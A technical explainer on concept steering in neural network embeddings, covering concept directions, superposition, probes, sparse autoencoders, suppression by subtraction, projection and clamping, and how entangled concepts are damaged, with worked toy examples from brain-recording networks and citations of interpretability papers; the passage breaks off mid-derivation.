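# Concept Steering in Neural Network Embeddings: Selective Removal and Wrecking-Ball Interventions

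## What is a concept direction, and what does it mean to steer one?

Concept steering changes a neural network's behavior without retraining it, by editing the numbers it computes partway through a run. Researchers use it to strengthen or suppress a concept in the output, such as a topic or a tone of voice. They also use it as an experiment. If removing a concept changes the output, the output presumably depended on that concept. This inference holds only if the edit removed the concept and little else, which is hard to achieve because the same numbers encode everything the network has extracted from its input.

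### Embeddings and directions

A neural network processes its input in a series of stages, or layers. At each layer the input takes the form of a list of numbers, its embedding at that layer (the literature also speaks of activations, hidden states and representations). Real embeddings are long. The three networks for brain recordings that Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, examined have embeddings of 128, 200 and 512 numbers. Three numbers are enough to show the principle. Suppose that a network reads recordings of brain activity from four patients and produces these embeddings:

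| Patient | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Younger, healthy | (1, 1, 0) |
| Younger, ill | (1, 1, 2) |
| Older, healthy | (4, 5, 0) |
| Older, ill | (4, 5, 2) |

Age is spread across the first two of the three numbers. Going from a younger patient to an older one in the same state of health always adds 3 to the first number and 4 to the second, so the vector (3, 4, 0) points from young to old. Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is the concept direction for age. We read a patient's age by taking the dot product of the embedding with this direction, which means multiplying the numbers pair by pair and adding the results. This gives 1.4 for both younger patients and 6.4 for both older ones. Illness has its own direction, (0, 0, 1).

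Steering moves an embedding along such a direction. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) describes this as replacing an embedding v with v + m·d, where d is the direction and m sets how far the embedding moves. With m = −5, the embedding of the older, ill patient becomes (1, 1, 2), the same as that of the younger, ill patient. The later layers then use the edited embedding.

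The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real networks resemble this example. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write an embedding as a sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the direction of one feature of the input and each x is how strongly that feature is present. The features can depend on the raw input in arbitrarily complicated ways, as long as the step from features to embedding is linear. They expect this format mainly because most of the arithmetic in a network consists of linear functions, and a unit in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step.

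The best-known evidence for concept directions comes from early word embeddings, in which "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". How far this generalises depends a lot on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. The survey also describes a network that learned the board game Othello from records of play. A linear classifier trained to identify which squares held black stones and which held white ones was right only 62 to 75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers used the labels "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, so the network did have a direction, but for a slightly different concept from the one a person would look for first.

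### Concepts that fill several dimensions

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that every feature has a linear direction, from a weak one, that some do. Known counterexamples rule out the strong hypothesis.

The clearest of them concerns the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found that language models place the seven days around a circle, in calendar order. A circle needs two dimensions. Latitude and longitude also need two, but they count as two one-dimensional features because each can vary independently of the other. No rotation of the weekday circle separates it into two independent features like these.

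Engels and colleagues then tested whether the models use the circle. They asked questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B, an openly available language model, answered 31 of the 49 correctly. They moved the embedding's position on the circle to that of a different day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this shifted the models' output towards the new answer almost as far as swapping the whole embedding did.

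*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) later confirmed the circular layout but found that the stretches between the days are, for practical purposes, empty. When the researchers moved an embedding around the circle at constant speed at an early layer, the output hardly changed near each day and changed abruptly in between. Moving an embedding halfway from Wednesday to Thursday shifted the hour the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours, so the midpoint does not represent Wednesday evening. A move of the same size in a direction outside the circle shifted the predicted hour by one to two hours. Weekdays are discrete, and the paper leaves open whether continuous concepts such as colour behave the same way.

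Suppressing the weekday therefore requires acting on a plane, because removing a single direction would leave part of the concept behind. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists other shapes, including spirals for numbers and concentric layers for a word's position in a sequence. It also lists relations, such as that between a company and its chief executive, for which researchers found no linear representation. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the strong claim is almost certainly false for current types of language model, but directions approximate some concepts well enough over a useful range. It seems right to treat a direction as an approximation and to check its quality for each concept.

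### More features than dimensions

In the four-patient example, each embedding had three numbers to represent two concepts. Real networks have to fit far more features into an embedding than it has numbers, so the features can't all have mutually perpendicular directions, because n dimensions allow at most n of those. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to store five features in two numbers. When the features were frequently present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

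Storing five features as directions in a plane makes them interfere with one another. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the dot product of two unit vectors at that angle is 0.31. If only one feature is present, at strength 1, reading along the five directions gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. The network stores the features f as x = Wf and recovers them as f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b), in the notation of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025). ReLU turns negative values into zero, and a slightly negative b pushes the 0.31s below zero so that they are removed too. This filtering works as long as few features are present at once.

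Larger embeddings have more room for concepts than a plane does, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is unclear how much of their toy results carries over to real networks. Still, wherever superposition occurs, steering an embedding along one concept's direction also changes its component along any other concept's direction that is not perpendicular to the first.

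### How researchers find a direction

The method that worked for the four patients is also the simplest one in practice. It subtracts the average embedding of examples that lack the concept from the average embedding of examples that have it. For instance, a direction for harmful requests comes from a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. This method, called "difference in means," is vulnerable to a poor choice of examples. If all the older patients had been ill and all the younger ones healthy, the subtraction would have given (3, 4, 2), and moving along that vector would have changed age and illness together.

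A linear probe, which takes more work, is a classifier that gives each number in the embedding a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and compares the total with a threshold. Its weights form a vector at right angles to the boundary between the two classes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) named this vector the concept activation vector in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To get one for "striped", they would collect photographs of striped things and random photographs, run both sets through an image network, and train the probe to tell the two sets of embeddings apart. They could then measure how much a small step along the vector raised the network's score for "zebra".

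Kim and colleagues warn that any set of images, even a random one, yields a vector. They therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random photographs, and trusted a vector only if the results stayed consistent. They also warn that related concepts give overlapping vectors. For example, the vectors for brown hair and black hair are far from perpendicular. When they ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes.

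Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe for illness gives three ill patients scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three healthy patients scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The ill patient has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of an ill and a healthy patient (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie counts as half, so a probe that gives everyone the same score gets 0.5, the same as guessing. A perfect probe gets 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

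Both of these methods need labelled examples of a concept that somebody has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, does without labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few of them. In terms of superposition, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes it, an SAE inverts the map of the toy model, going from the crowded embedding back to the separate features. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues use a variant with the formulas

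z = TopK(W_enc (a − μ)/σ, k)  and  â = W_dec z + b_dec.

The left-hand formula encodes the embedding a. It puts the embedding's numbers on a common scale using their means μ and standard deviations σ, computes a score for each feature in the dictionary, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The right-hand formula decodes by multiplying each remaining score by its feature's direction and adding the results to a fixed offset. Training adjusts the matrices until the reconstruction â is close to a. For an embedding of 128 numbers, a typical dictionary in the study has 1,024 features, of which 64 are active at a time.

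The older, ill patient illustrates the principle again, if we ignore the rescaling and the offset. Suppose the dictionary contains (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1) among many other entries, and only these two are active, with scores 6.4 and 2. Decoding gives (3.84, 5.12, 2), while the original embedding is (4, 5, 2). A small mismatch like this is typical because an SAE reconstructs embeddings only approximately. Researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it. The most famous feature, found in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, stands for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers raised its value, the model wrote more about the bridge.

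A direction that detects a concept well may still steer it badly. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared the methods on 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. They measured detection by AUROC. To test steering, they steered the model towards each concept while it answered ordinary instructions, and another language model gave each answer separate ratings from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating on any one of them lowers it sharply.

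| Source of the direction | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The probe detects concepts as well as the difference in means does but steers less than half as well. This is probably because a probe's weights are chosen to separate two groups, not to move an embedding from one group to the other. For example, an embedding's first number might be the concept plus some noise, and its second number the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise, so its vector is (1, −1). But the two groups differ only in the first number, so steering along (1, −1) needlessly changes the second. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the same point about image networks, where a classifier may separate two classes even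 though no consistent direction exists for manipulating them.

The SAE figures warrant some caution because the dictionary's labels came from an automatic procedure that favours individual words over abstract ideas. Choosing features using labelled examples raised detection to 0.917 but lowered the steering score to 0.157. Wu and colleagues also tested how well a method adds a concept, and the ranking might differ for suppressing one.

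### The selectivity problem

Suppose a hospital uses a network to sort brain recordings into normal and abnormal, and a doctor suspects that its classifications depend on the patient's age. The doctor can test this by suppressing age in the embeddings and checking whether the network can still recognise disease. Age is the target concept, which the edit is meant to change, and disease is an off-target concept, which the edit should not affect. Selective suppression lowers the AUROC of a probe for age towards 0.5 and leaves the AUROC of a probe for disease roughly unchanged.

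This worked perfectly for the four patients above because the directions for age and illness were perpendicular. In a trained network, they may not be. If older patients in the training data were ill more often, or if the two concepts share features for some other reason, removing age also removes some of the disease information. Researchers call such concepts entangled. The age probe's score falls whether or not disease information is lost, so a doctor who looked only at that score would conclude that the suppression had succeeded.

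The term "wrecking-ball" intervention comes from a study of neural networks for brain recordings that Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues released in May 2026. It describes a suppression that damages off-target concepts about as much as its target. For example, they could suppress age selectively in the second and third layers of a network named SleepFM, but suppressing it in the fourth layer of another, LaBraM, also reduced how well disease could be read from the network.

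## How does suppressing a concept change the embedding and the output?

To suppress a concept, researchers usually subtract a fixed vector from the embedding, project the embedding, or clamp features of a sparse autoencoder. These edits can give the same result when the concept is present in the embedding, but they differ in what they do when it is absent. A good suppression would leave the embedding unchanged in that case.

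### Subtraction, projection and clamping

Let h be the original embedding, h′ the edited one and v the concept direction, a unit vector. Subtraction computes

h′ = h − αv,

where the strength α is the same for every input. Projection computes

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

The dot product h·v measures how much of the concept direction v the embedding h contains. Projection subtracts exactly that amount, which leaves a dot product of zero. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) lists this method, under the name directional ablation, among the popular steering methods, along with activation addition.

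The four patients from the previous section show the difference. Their concept direction for age was (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the readings were 1.4 for the younger patients and 6.4 for the older ones. For the two healthy patients, the edits give these embeddings:

| Edit | Younger patient, (1, 1, 0) | Older patient, (4, 5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 5v | (−2, −3, 0), reading −3.6 | (1, 1, 0), reading 1.4 |
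| Project out v | (0.16, −0.12, 0), reading 0 | (0.16, −0.12, 0), reading 0 |
| Project out v, then add 1.4v | (1, 1, 0), reading 1.4 | (1, 1, 0), reading 1.4 |

Subtraction turns the older patient into a younger one, as in the previous section, but it also pushes the younger patient to a reading that no real patient has. Language models show a similar effect in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), where subtraction and projection suppressed the target concept about equally well, but subtraction raised prediction error more than projection did on texts that lacked the concept.

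Projection gives both patients the same embedding, but it isn't the embedding of a younger patient. Youth corresponds to a reading of 1.4 in this example, not to zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that this is the normal situation, because the typical level of a concept is rarely "none" and typical embeddings lie far from the origin. They add a correction that moves the reading to its average among examples without the concept. If μ₀ is the average embedding of those examples, the edit becomes

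h′ = h − (h·v)v + (μ₀·v)v.

The edit in the last row of the table uses this formula, and it is the only one that leaves the younger patient unchanged. When Marshall and colleagues projected out a direction in a recurrent language model without this correction, the model produced strings of digits and symbols, but with the correction it wrote coherent text. Other language models still work after plain projection.

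*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that, in image networks, fixing parts of an embedding at zero did less damage than fixing them at their average over the training set. This may be because zero is an ordinary value in such networks, where many units are switched off for any given image. The result differs from that of Marshall and colleagues but doesn't contradict it, because the average covered all training images, not just those without a particular concept. In both cases, it seems safest to move the embedding to a value that the later layers often receive.

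Clamping works through a sparse autoencoder. It encodes h as a list of feature scores, sets the score z of the chosen feature to a fixed value c, and decodes the list again. Since the reconstruction is only approximate, Wu and colleagues compute the reconstruction error before the edit and add it back afterwards. Decoding is linear, so everything except the clamped feature cancels out, and (ignoring any rescaling of the inputs) the whole procedure reduces to

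h′ = h + (c − z)d,

where d is the feature's direction. Clamping to zero is therefore a subtraction whose strength depends on the input. If the feature is inactive, z is already zero and the embedding doesn't change at all. Projection would still change it whenever h·d is not zero, for example because some other active feature overlaps with d.

The error that is added back contains whatever the SAE failed to capture. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) cautions that an SAE's features need not be exhaustive, so part of the target concept may survive in the error. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a variant that passes on only the decoded reconstruction, which discards the error for every input, including those without the concept. With the small dictionary from the previous section, the younger, ill patient's embedding (1, 1, 2) would become (0.84, 1.12, 2) even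 if the clamp changed nothing.

Wu and colleagues found that clamping steered worse on average than adding the feature's direction, though clamping did much better in the larger of their two models. This result may not hold for suppression, where clamping's advantage on inputs that lack the concept matters most.

### Side effects on other concepts

A linear probe for some other concept computes w·h, where w is its weight vector, and possibly adds a constant. Putting the projected embedding into this formula gives

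w·h′ = w·h − (h·v)(w·v).

The probe's score changes by the reading of the target concept multiplied by w·v, the overlap between the probe and the concept direction. If the two vectors are perpendicular, the overlap is zero and the score does not change. Subtraction changes the score by −α(w·v), and clamping changes it by (c − z)(w·d). The same formulas apply to a unit in the next layer that starts by taking a weighted sum of the embedding.

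Suppose v = (1, 0, 0), h = (2, 1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), so the overlap between v and w is 0.6. The other concept's score starts at 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Projection changes the embedding to (0, 1, 0) and lowers the score to 0.8, a loss of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Subtracting 3v changes the embedding to (−1, 1, 0) and lowers the score to 0.2, a loss of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. If the target concept had already been absent, as in (0, 1, 0), subtraction would have lowered the score from 0.8 to −1.0, while projection would not have changed it.

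When another concept's direction overlaps negatively with the target's, suppressing a target that is present raises the other concept's score. With w = (−0.6, 0.8, 0), projection raises the score of h from −0.4 to 0.8 because it removes the target's contribution of −1.2.

However, projecting out one concept can weaken another even when their overlap is negative. In the pentagon of features from the previous section, two directions that are not neighbours have an overlap of −0.81. Suppose an embedding contains only one of these features, at strength 1, and we project out the other. The reading h·v is then also −0.81, so the score changes by −(−0.81)(−0.81) = −0.65 and falls from 1 to 0.35. For two neighbouring directions, whose overlap is 0.31, the score falls by only 0.10. When a unit-length embedding contains only the off-target concept, projection removes a share of that concept's score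 equal to the square of the overlap, whatever its sign, so small overlaps weaken each concept only slightly.

In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) shows that suppressing a concept can lower accuracy on one class and raise it on another. In a network that sorts photographs into ten classes, an SAE feature for towers was active on churches and on some old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Flovik suppressed the feature by shrinking the weights that connect the relevant numbers in the embedding to the classes, which has the same effect as shrinking the numbers themselves. Accuracy fell for petrol pumps and rose slightly for chain saws, and strengthening the feature did the reverse. This suggests that towers counted as evidence against chain saws.

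Churches were largely unaffected, even though the feature was often active on them. Flovik attributes this to other features that also indicate a church, such as stained glass and steeples. A class's score can fall without changing the network's decision, so the class that loses the most accuracy isn't necessarily the one that overlaps most with the suppressed feature.

### Why subtraction leaves AUROC unchanged

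Subtracting αv from every embedding lowers all the scores of a linear probe with weights w by the same amount, α(w·v). The order of the scores stays the same, so AUROC can't change, because it depends only on that order.

The result also holds for the target concept. Subtracting 5v lowers the younger patients' age reading from 1.4 to −3.6 and the older patients' from 6.4 to 1.4. The older patients still have the higher readings, so the AUROC remains 1. But a probe with its threshold at 3.9, the midpoint between the original readings, now classifies all four patients as young, and its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. A new threshold would restore the accuracy, because age is still as readable as before.

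*Mochi* (2026) tests how shifting embeddings affects classification, using 800 artificial embeddings of 64 numbers each, in two well-separated clusters. Shifting all of them along the line between the clusters left a linear readout almost perfectly accurate, because its fitting included an adjustable constant that absorbed the shift. But the accuracy of a classifier whose boundary was anchored to the origin fell towards 50%, even though the distances between the embeddings had not changed. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) prefers AUROC to accuracy partly because accuracy depends on a threshold, and no single threshold is comparable across different types of probe.

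More generally, *When, Not How Much* (2026) proves that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores preserves AUROC, as long as it is the same for all the scores ranked together. If a hospital subtracted the age vector only from recordings it had flagged as coming from older patients, those recordings' scores would shift relative to the others and the AUROC could change.

Projection has no such invariance because the amount it removes depends on the embedding. All four patients end up with an age reading of zero, so the AUROC for age falls to 0.5. The order of off-target scores can also change. With v = (1, 0, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) as before, the embedding (2, 1, 0) scores 2.0 and (0, 2, 0) scores 1.6. After projection, the scores are 0.8 and 1.6. If the first embedding is the positive example, projection reverses a correct ranking.

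### What later layers do to the edit

Subtraction leaves AUROC unchanged at the edited layer and through any later linear steps. But networks also contain nonlinear steps, which can turn an equal shift into unequal changes.

ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, is the simplest case. If a unit receives 3 from one input and 1 from another, subtracting 3 from both values gives 0 and −2, and ReLU turns both into 0. The unit's output is then the same for both inputs, so its AUROC falls to 0.5.

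Language models also normalise their embeddings between layers. RMSNorm, a common version of this step, rescales each embedding to a standard length. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that this preserves an embedding's direction but multiplies embeddings of different lengths by different factors. Suppose the embeddings are (3, 4) and (0, 4), and normalisation rescales each to length 1. A probe that reads the second number after this step gives 0.8 and 1. Subtracting 3 from the first number of both embeddings changes them to (0, 4) and (−3, 4). After normalisation the same probe gives 1 and 0.8, so the ranking has reversed. By the overlap formula, the edit should not have affected the probe, because the probe reads a direction perpendicular to the one we edited.

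A linear approximation works for small edits. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) approximates the change in a later layer's output as J·Δh, where Δh is the edit and J is a matrix describing how sensitive that output is to small changes in each number of the embedding. The error grows with the square of the edit's size, so halving the edit cuts the error to about a quarter. But J depends on the embedding, so subtracting the same small vector from every input's embedding can change the later layer's output differently for each input.

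Normalisation can also weaken an edit. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors for individual layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open language model for mathematics, and found that those at layers 23 and 24 worked less well than their neighbours. The researchers then inserted vectors after each step between layers 24 and 25. Performance largely recovered once the vector came after the normalisation at the start of layer 25, so that step had been limiting its effect. Increasing the strength, α, is not a simple fix, because a large enough vector outweighs everything else in the embedding. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows why, proving that the combined contribution of the later layers stays bounded however large α becomes.

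Because of these effects, it matters where a probe is placed. A probe at the edited layer measures the geometry of the edit, and subtraction leaves its AUROC unchanged by construction. A probe at a later layer also measures how the layers in between responded to the edit.

### Why a readable concept may not be steerable

A probe shows that an embedding contains information about a concept, but steering works only if later layers use that information along the edited direction.

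Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, compared how well a probe can detect a concept at each layer with how well steering works there. One set of prompts covered five tasks, including continuing sequences such as the days of the week. At every layer of Gemma 2 2B, a trained linear probe classified the answers with more than 93% accuracy. Billa then computed a difference-in-means direction at each layer, added it to prompts with a different answer, and measured how much the probability of the target answer rose. In the early layers it didn't rise at all. For sequences, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

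The probe's success is weak evidence because a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups when each embedding has 2,304 numbers and each task has only a few hundred prompts. Billa therefore used the logit lens, which requires no training. It applies the model's final output step directly to an intermediate embedding and checks whether the correct answer ranks first. In Gemma 2 2B, logit lens accuracy was zero for all five tasks through layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24.

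To find out which concepts can be steered, Billa built a separate set of 24 two-way contrasts, such as Europe against Asia, with similar prompts and equal group sizes. A concept's highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer predicted its largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five language models. The explanation is similar to the overlap formula. If the final step is roughly linear, adding a direction d raises the answers that d produces when passed through that step. For the continents direction, the target word ranked third in the model's vocabulary, and steering raised its probability by 0.198. For the direction for odd and even numbers, the target ranked below more than 13,000 other words and word fragments, and steering raised its probability by only 0.006, even though the concept could be read moderately well with the logit lens.

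Some of the correlation comes from concepts that could be neither read with the logit lens nor steered, and these cases are easy to predict. Without the concepts whose logit-lens accuracy was below 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, though it stayed at 0.84 or higher in the other three. Depth also explains part of the pattern across layers, since logit-lens accuracy and steering effects both increase towards the end of the network. Billa found that a correlation of 0.51 remained after controlling for depth. The experiments used one-word answers, and most experiments strengthened a concept. In one demonstration that subtracted a direction instead, the edit changed a small Llama model's answers at layer 13 but not at the first layer.

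A concept direction can also fail because it comes from a good probe. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions between a probe and the difference in means. They used the formula

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

rescaled to unit length. Here Δμ is the difference between the two class averages, I is the identity matrix, and Σ describes how the numbers in the embedding vary together among examples of the same class. When λ is small, the formula corrects for this variation, as a good probe does. When λ is very large, the correction disappears and w points along Δμ. A larger push usually has a larger effect, so for a fair comparison they read each direction's steering effect at the strength that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same small amount.

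Sadeghi and Becker applied this to truthfulness and sentiment in three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference in means reached only 0.60 to 0.89. But the best directions for steering always lay closer to the difference in means. The best truthfulness probe moved the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as far as the difference in means did. When they repeated the comparison at several depths, the pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

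The overlap formula accounts for much of this. Suppose the models' preference for true answers responds only to movement along Δμ. A push of length a along w then has the same effect as a push of length a(w·u) along u, the unit vector in the direction of Δμ. At the probe end of the range, the overlap w·u was 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as one along u. For truthfulness, the formula therefore predicted that the probe would steer 33 to 38% as well as the difference in means. The measured values were 21% in Llama, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma, so the prediction was reasonably close for two models and far off for the third.

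The sentiment results depended strongly on the texts. At one fixed setting close to the best probes, the direction steered 76 to 100% as well as the difference in means when the probe used longer passages than the steering prompts, but only 22 to 54% as well when both used the same text. A concept direction from one type of text may therefore be much less useful on another. Sadeghi and Becker also strengthened concepts rather than removing them, and measured shifts in preference, which may not change a model's answer.

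An edit is also more likely to change the answer when the model's decision was close. A further experiment steered the three models towards saying that they didn't know the answer to a factual question. Among wrong answers that a model rarely repeated when asked again, steering increased the share of abstentions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Among wrong answers that it repeated consistently, the increases were only 5, 4 and 2 points. Steering along random directions with the same side effect on neutral text also affected the uncertain answers more than the confident ones in every model, though much less than the chosen direction did.

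Other ways of choosing a direction can have the same problem as probes. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a direction to make a model's answers more accurate, including a probe's weights, a difference in means and several trained methods. The outputs changed but didn't become more accurate, although the evaluations were small.

If a doctor suppresses age in a network that makes diagnoses from brain recordings and the diagnosis doesn't change, the reason is unclear. The network may not use age, or its later layers may get age from a direction that the edit barely affected. One way to investigate is to move the embedding by various amounts, both forward and backward along the edited direction, and see whether the diagnosis ever changes.

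## Why can suppressing one concept damage the whole embedding?

Suppressing a target concept can damage others because they are entangled with it, because the edit is too strong, or because the edit changes too much of the embedding at once. It helps to know the cause. For example, weakening the edit fixes the problem if it was too strong, but if the concepts are entangled, it reduces the damage only by also suppressing the target less.

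### Entanglement in the data and in the geometry

Two concepts can be entangled because they occur together in the data or because their directions overlap in the embedding. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues report such entanglement between age and pathology in brain recordings. Balancing the examples can remove a correlation in the data but can't change the geometry of a trained network.

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with the same four embeddings as before. Of these, 40 are older and ill, (4, 5, 2), 10 are older and healthy, (4, 5, 0), 10 are younger and ill, (1, 1, 2), and 40 are younger and healthy, (1, 1, 0). The directions for age, (0.6, 0.8, 0), and illness, (0, 0, 1), are still perpendicular, so it is possible to remove age without touching illness. But the average third number is 1.6 among the older patients and 0.4 among the younger ones, so the difference in means for age is (3,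 4, 1.2). Projecting out this vector, scaled to length 1, changes the number that carries illness:

| Patient | Illness before | Illness after |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, healthy | 0 | −0.32 |
| Younger, ill | 2 | 1.57 |
| Older, healthy | 0 | −1.45 |
| Older, ill | 2 | 0.44 |

The gap between the lowest-scoring ill patient and the highest-scoring healthy one shrinks from 2 to 0.76. AUROC is still 1 because the toy data has no noise, but with real recordings a narrower gap would mean more errors. If each age group had the same share of ill patients, the difference in means would be (3, 4, 0) and the removal would be perfect.

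Correlation in the data can also lower a probe's AUROC even when the edit is perfect. If we pick one ill and one healthy patient at random from the 100, the ill patient is older and the healthy one younger with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and they are in the same age group with probability 0.32. If ties count as half, age alone predicts illness with an AUROC of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. If illness is hard to read directly, a probe trained on these patients will rely partly on age, and it will lose that part of its score when the edit removes age. A probe trained on an age-balanced sample would avoid this loss.

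Balancing the patients doesn't help when the directions themselves overlap. If the network had stored illness along (0.48, 0.64, 0.6), its overlap with the age direction would be 0.8, and removing age would take away 0.8² = 64% of the illness score. The network may have learned such an overlap from correlated training data, but balancing the data after training would not undo it.

A common measure of entanglement between two concepts is the cosine between their directions, which is the dot product of the two vectors after scaling both to length 1. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (2026) uses this measure and computes each direction by averaging the SAE feature scores over examples with the concept, then subtracting the average over the whole pool. A cosine near 0 indicates that the concepts are independent, a large positive one that they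 activate together, and a large negative one that they exclude each other.

Suppose we calculate this cosine for the 100 patients, using an SAE with one feature for age and another for illness. Compared with the average patient, older patients score 2.5 higher on age and 0.6 higher on illness. Ill patients score 1.5 higher on age and 1 higher on illness. The cosine between (2.5, 0.6) and (1.5, 1) is 0.94, which suggests almost complete entanglement even though the features are completely separate. In a balanced sample, the cosine would be zero.

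The SAE can also add its own entanglement. In the same study, a substantial share of the concept-encoding features in the smallest dictionaries responded to more than one kind of concept, such as disease and demographics. This share fell steadily as the dictionaries grew, so the paper attributes this entanglement to the small dictionaries' limited capacity rather than to the network. Clamping a shared feature changes both concepts even if the network represents them separately.

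### Damage to similar concepts

If similar concepts share directions or features, suppressing one of them should mostly damage its neighbours. Image generators provide good evidence of this, though it comes from editing a model's weights and not its embeddings. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SELECT*, removed ten concepts, including cats, ambulances and the Eiffel Tower, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which generates images from text. Their method redirects the target to another concept, called the anchor, so that a prompt for a cat might produce a wolf. They kept the algorithm and its settings fixed and changed only the anchor. They then measured how far the model's response to each concept fell:

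| Type of anchor | Example for "cat" | Drop for target | Drop for neighbours | Drop for random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same concept | kitten | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.22% |
| Visually similar | tiger | 10.1% | 2.0% | 0.20% |
| Generic or empty | animal | 12.9% | 2.6% | 0.28% |
| Sibling | wolf | 15.5% | 2.3% | 0.28% |
| Unrelated | chair | 25.3% | 4.5% | 0.44% |

With every type of anchor, response scores fell about 6 to 10 times as much for neighbouring concepts as for random ones. The target's small drops probably still amount to removal, because the score stays well above zero even for images that don't show the concept. In a later test on cats, a similarity score fell only from 27.7 to 21.0, but the share of images a classifier recognised as cats fell from 100% to zero.

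Unrelated anchors suppressed the target most and also did the most damage. Sibling anchors, which share the target's category but differ in its defining attributes, did the least damage to neighbours relative to how much they suppressed the target. With sibling anchors, neighbours lost 0.15 percentage points for each point of target suppression, compared with 0.18 for unrelated anchors and 0.33 for anchors that were nearly the same concept as the target.

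SELECT picks a sibling anchor automatically and gives the erasure algorithm a list of other siblings to protect. In a test on nine objects, a classifier still recognised the target in 0.5% of images after erasure with SELECT, compared with 46% for an empty anchor and 36% for a generic one. The classifier recognised the neighbours in 91 to 93% of images in all three cases. However, SELECT protected neighbours while the other two versions protected random concepts, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the anchor.

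Zhang and colleagues also studied why some concepts resist removal. They copied parts of the edited model into the original, one at a time, to see which parts produced the effect. The more evenly the effect was spread across the model, the more of the target tended to survive, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.41 within each of three categories of concept. When removal is incomplete, the obvious response is to make the edit stronger or broader, and either change can cause damage even when the concepts aren't entangled.

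### Excessive strength

Subtracting αv moves all the embeddings by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same. The trouble starts when a later layer normalises their length. Take two embeddings h₁ and h₂ that have length 1 and are perpendicular both to each other and to v. After the subtraction, their dot product is

(h₁ − αv)·(h₂ − αv) = h₁·h₂ − α(h₁·v) − α(h₂·v) + α²(v·v) = α².

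The first three terms are zero because the vectors are perpendicular, and v·v is 1. The squared length of each edited embedding is 1 + α², so the cosine between them is

α²/(α² + 1).

Normalisation also shrinks the part of each edited embedding that came from the original by a factor of 1/√(1 + α²):

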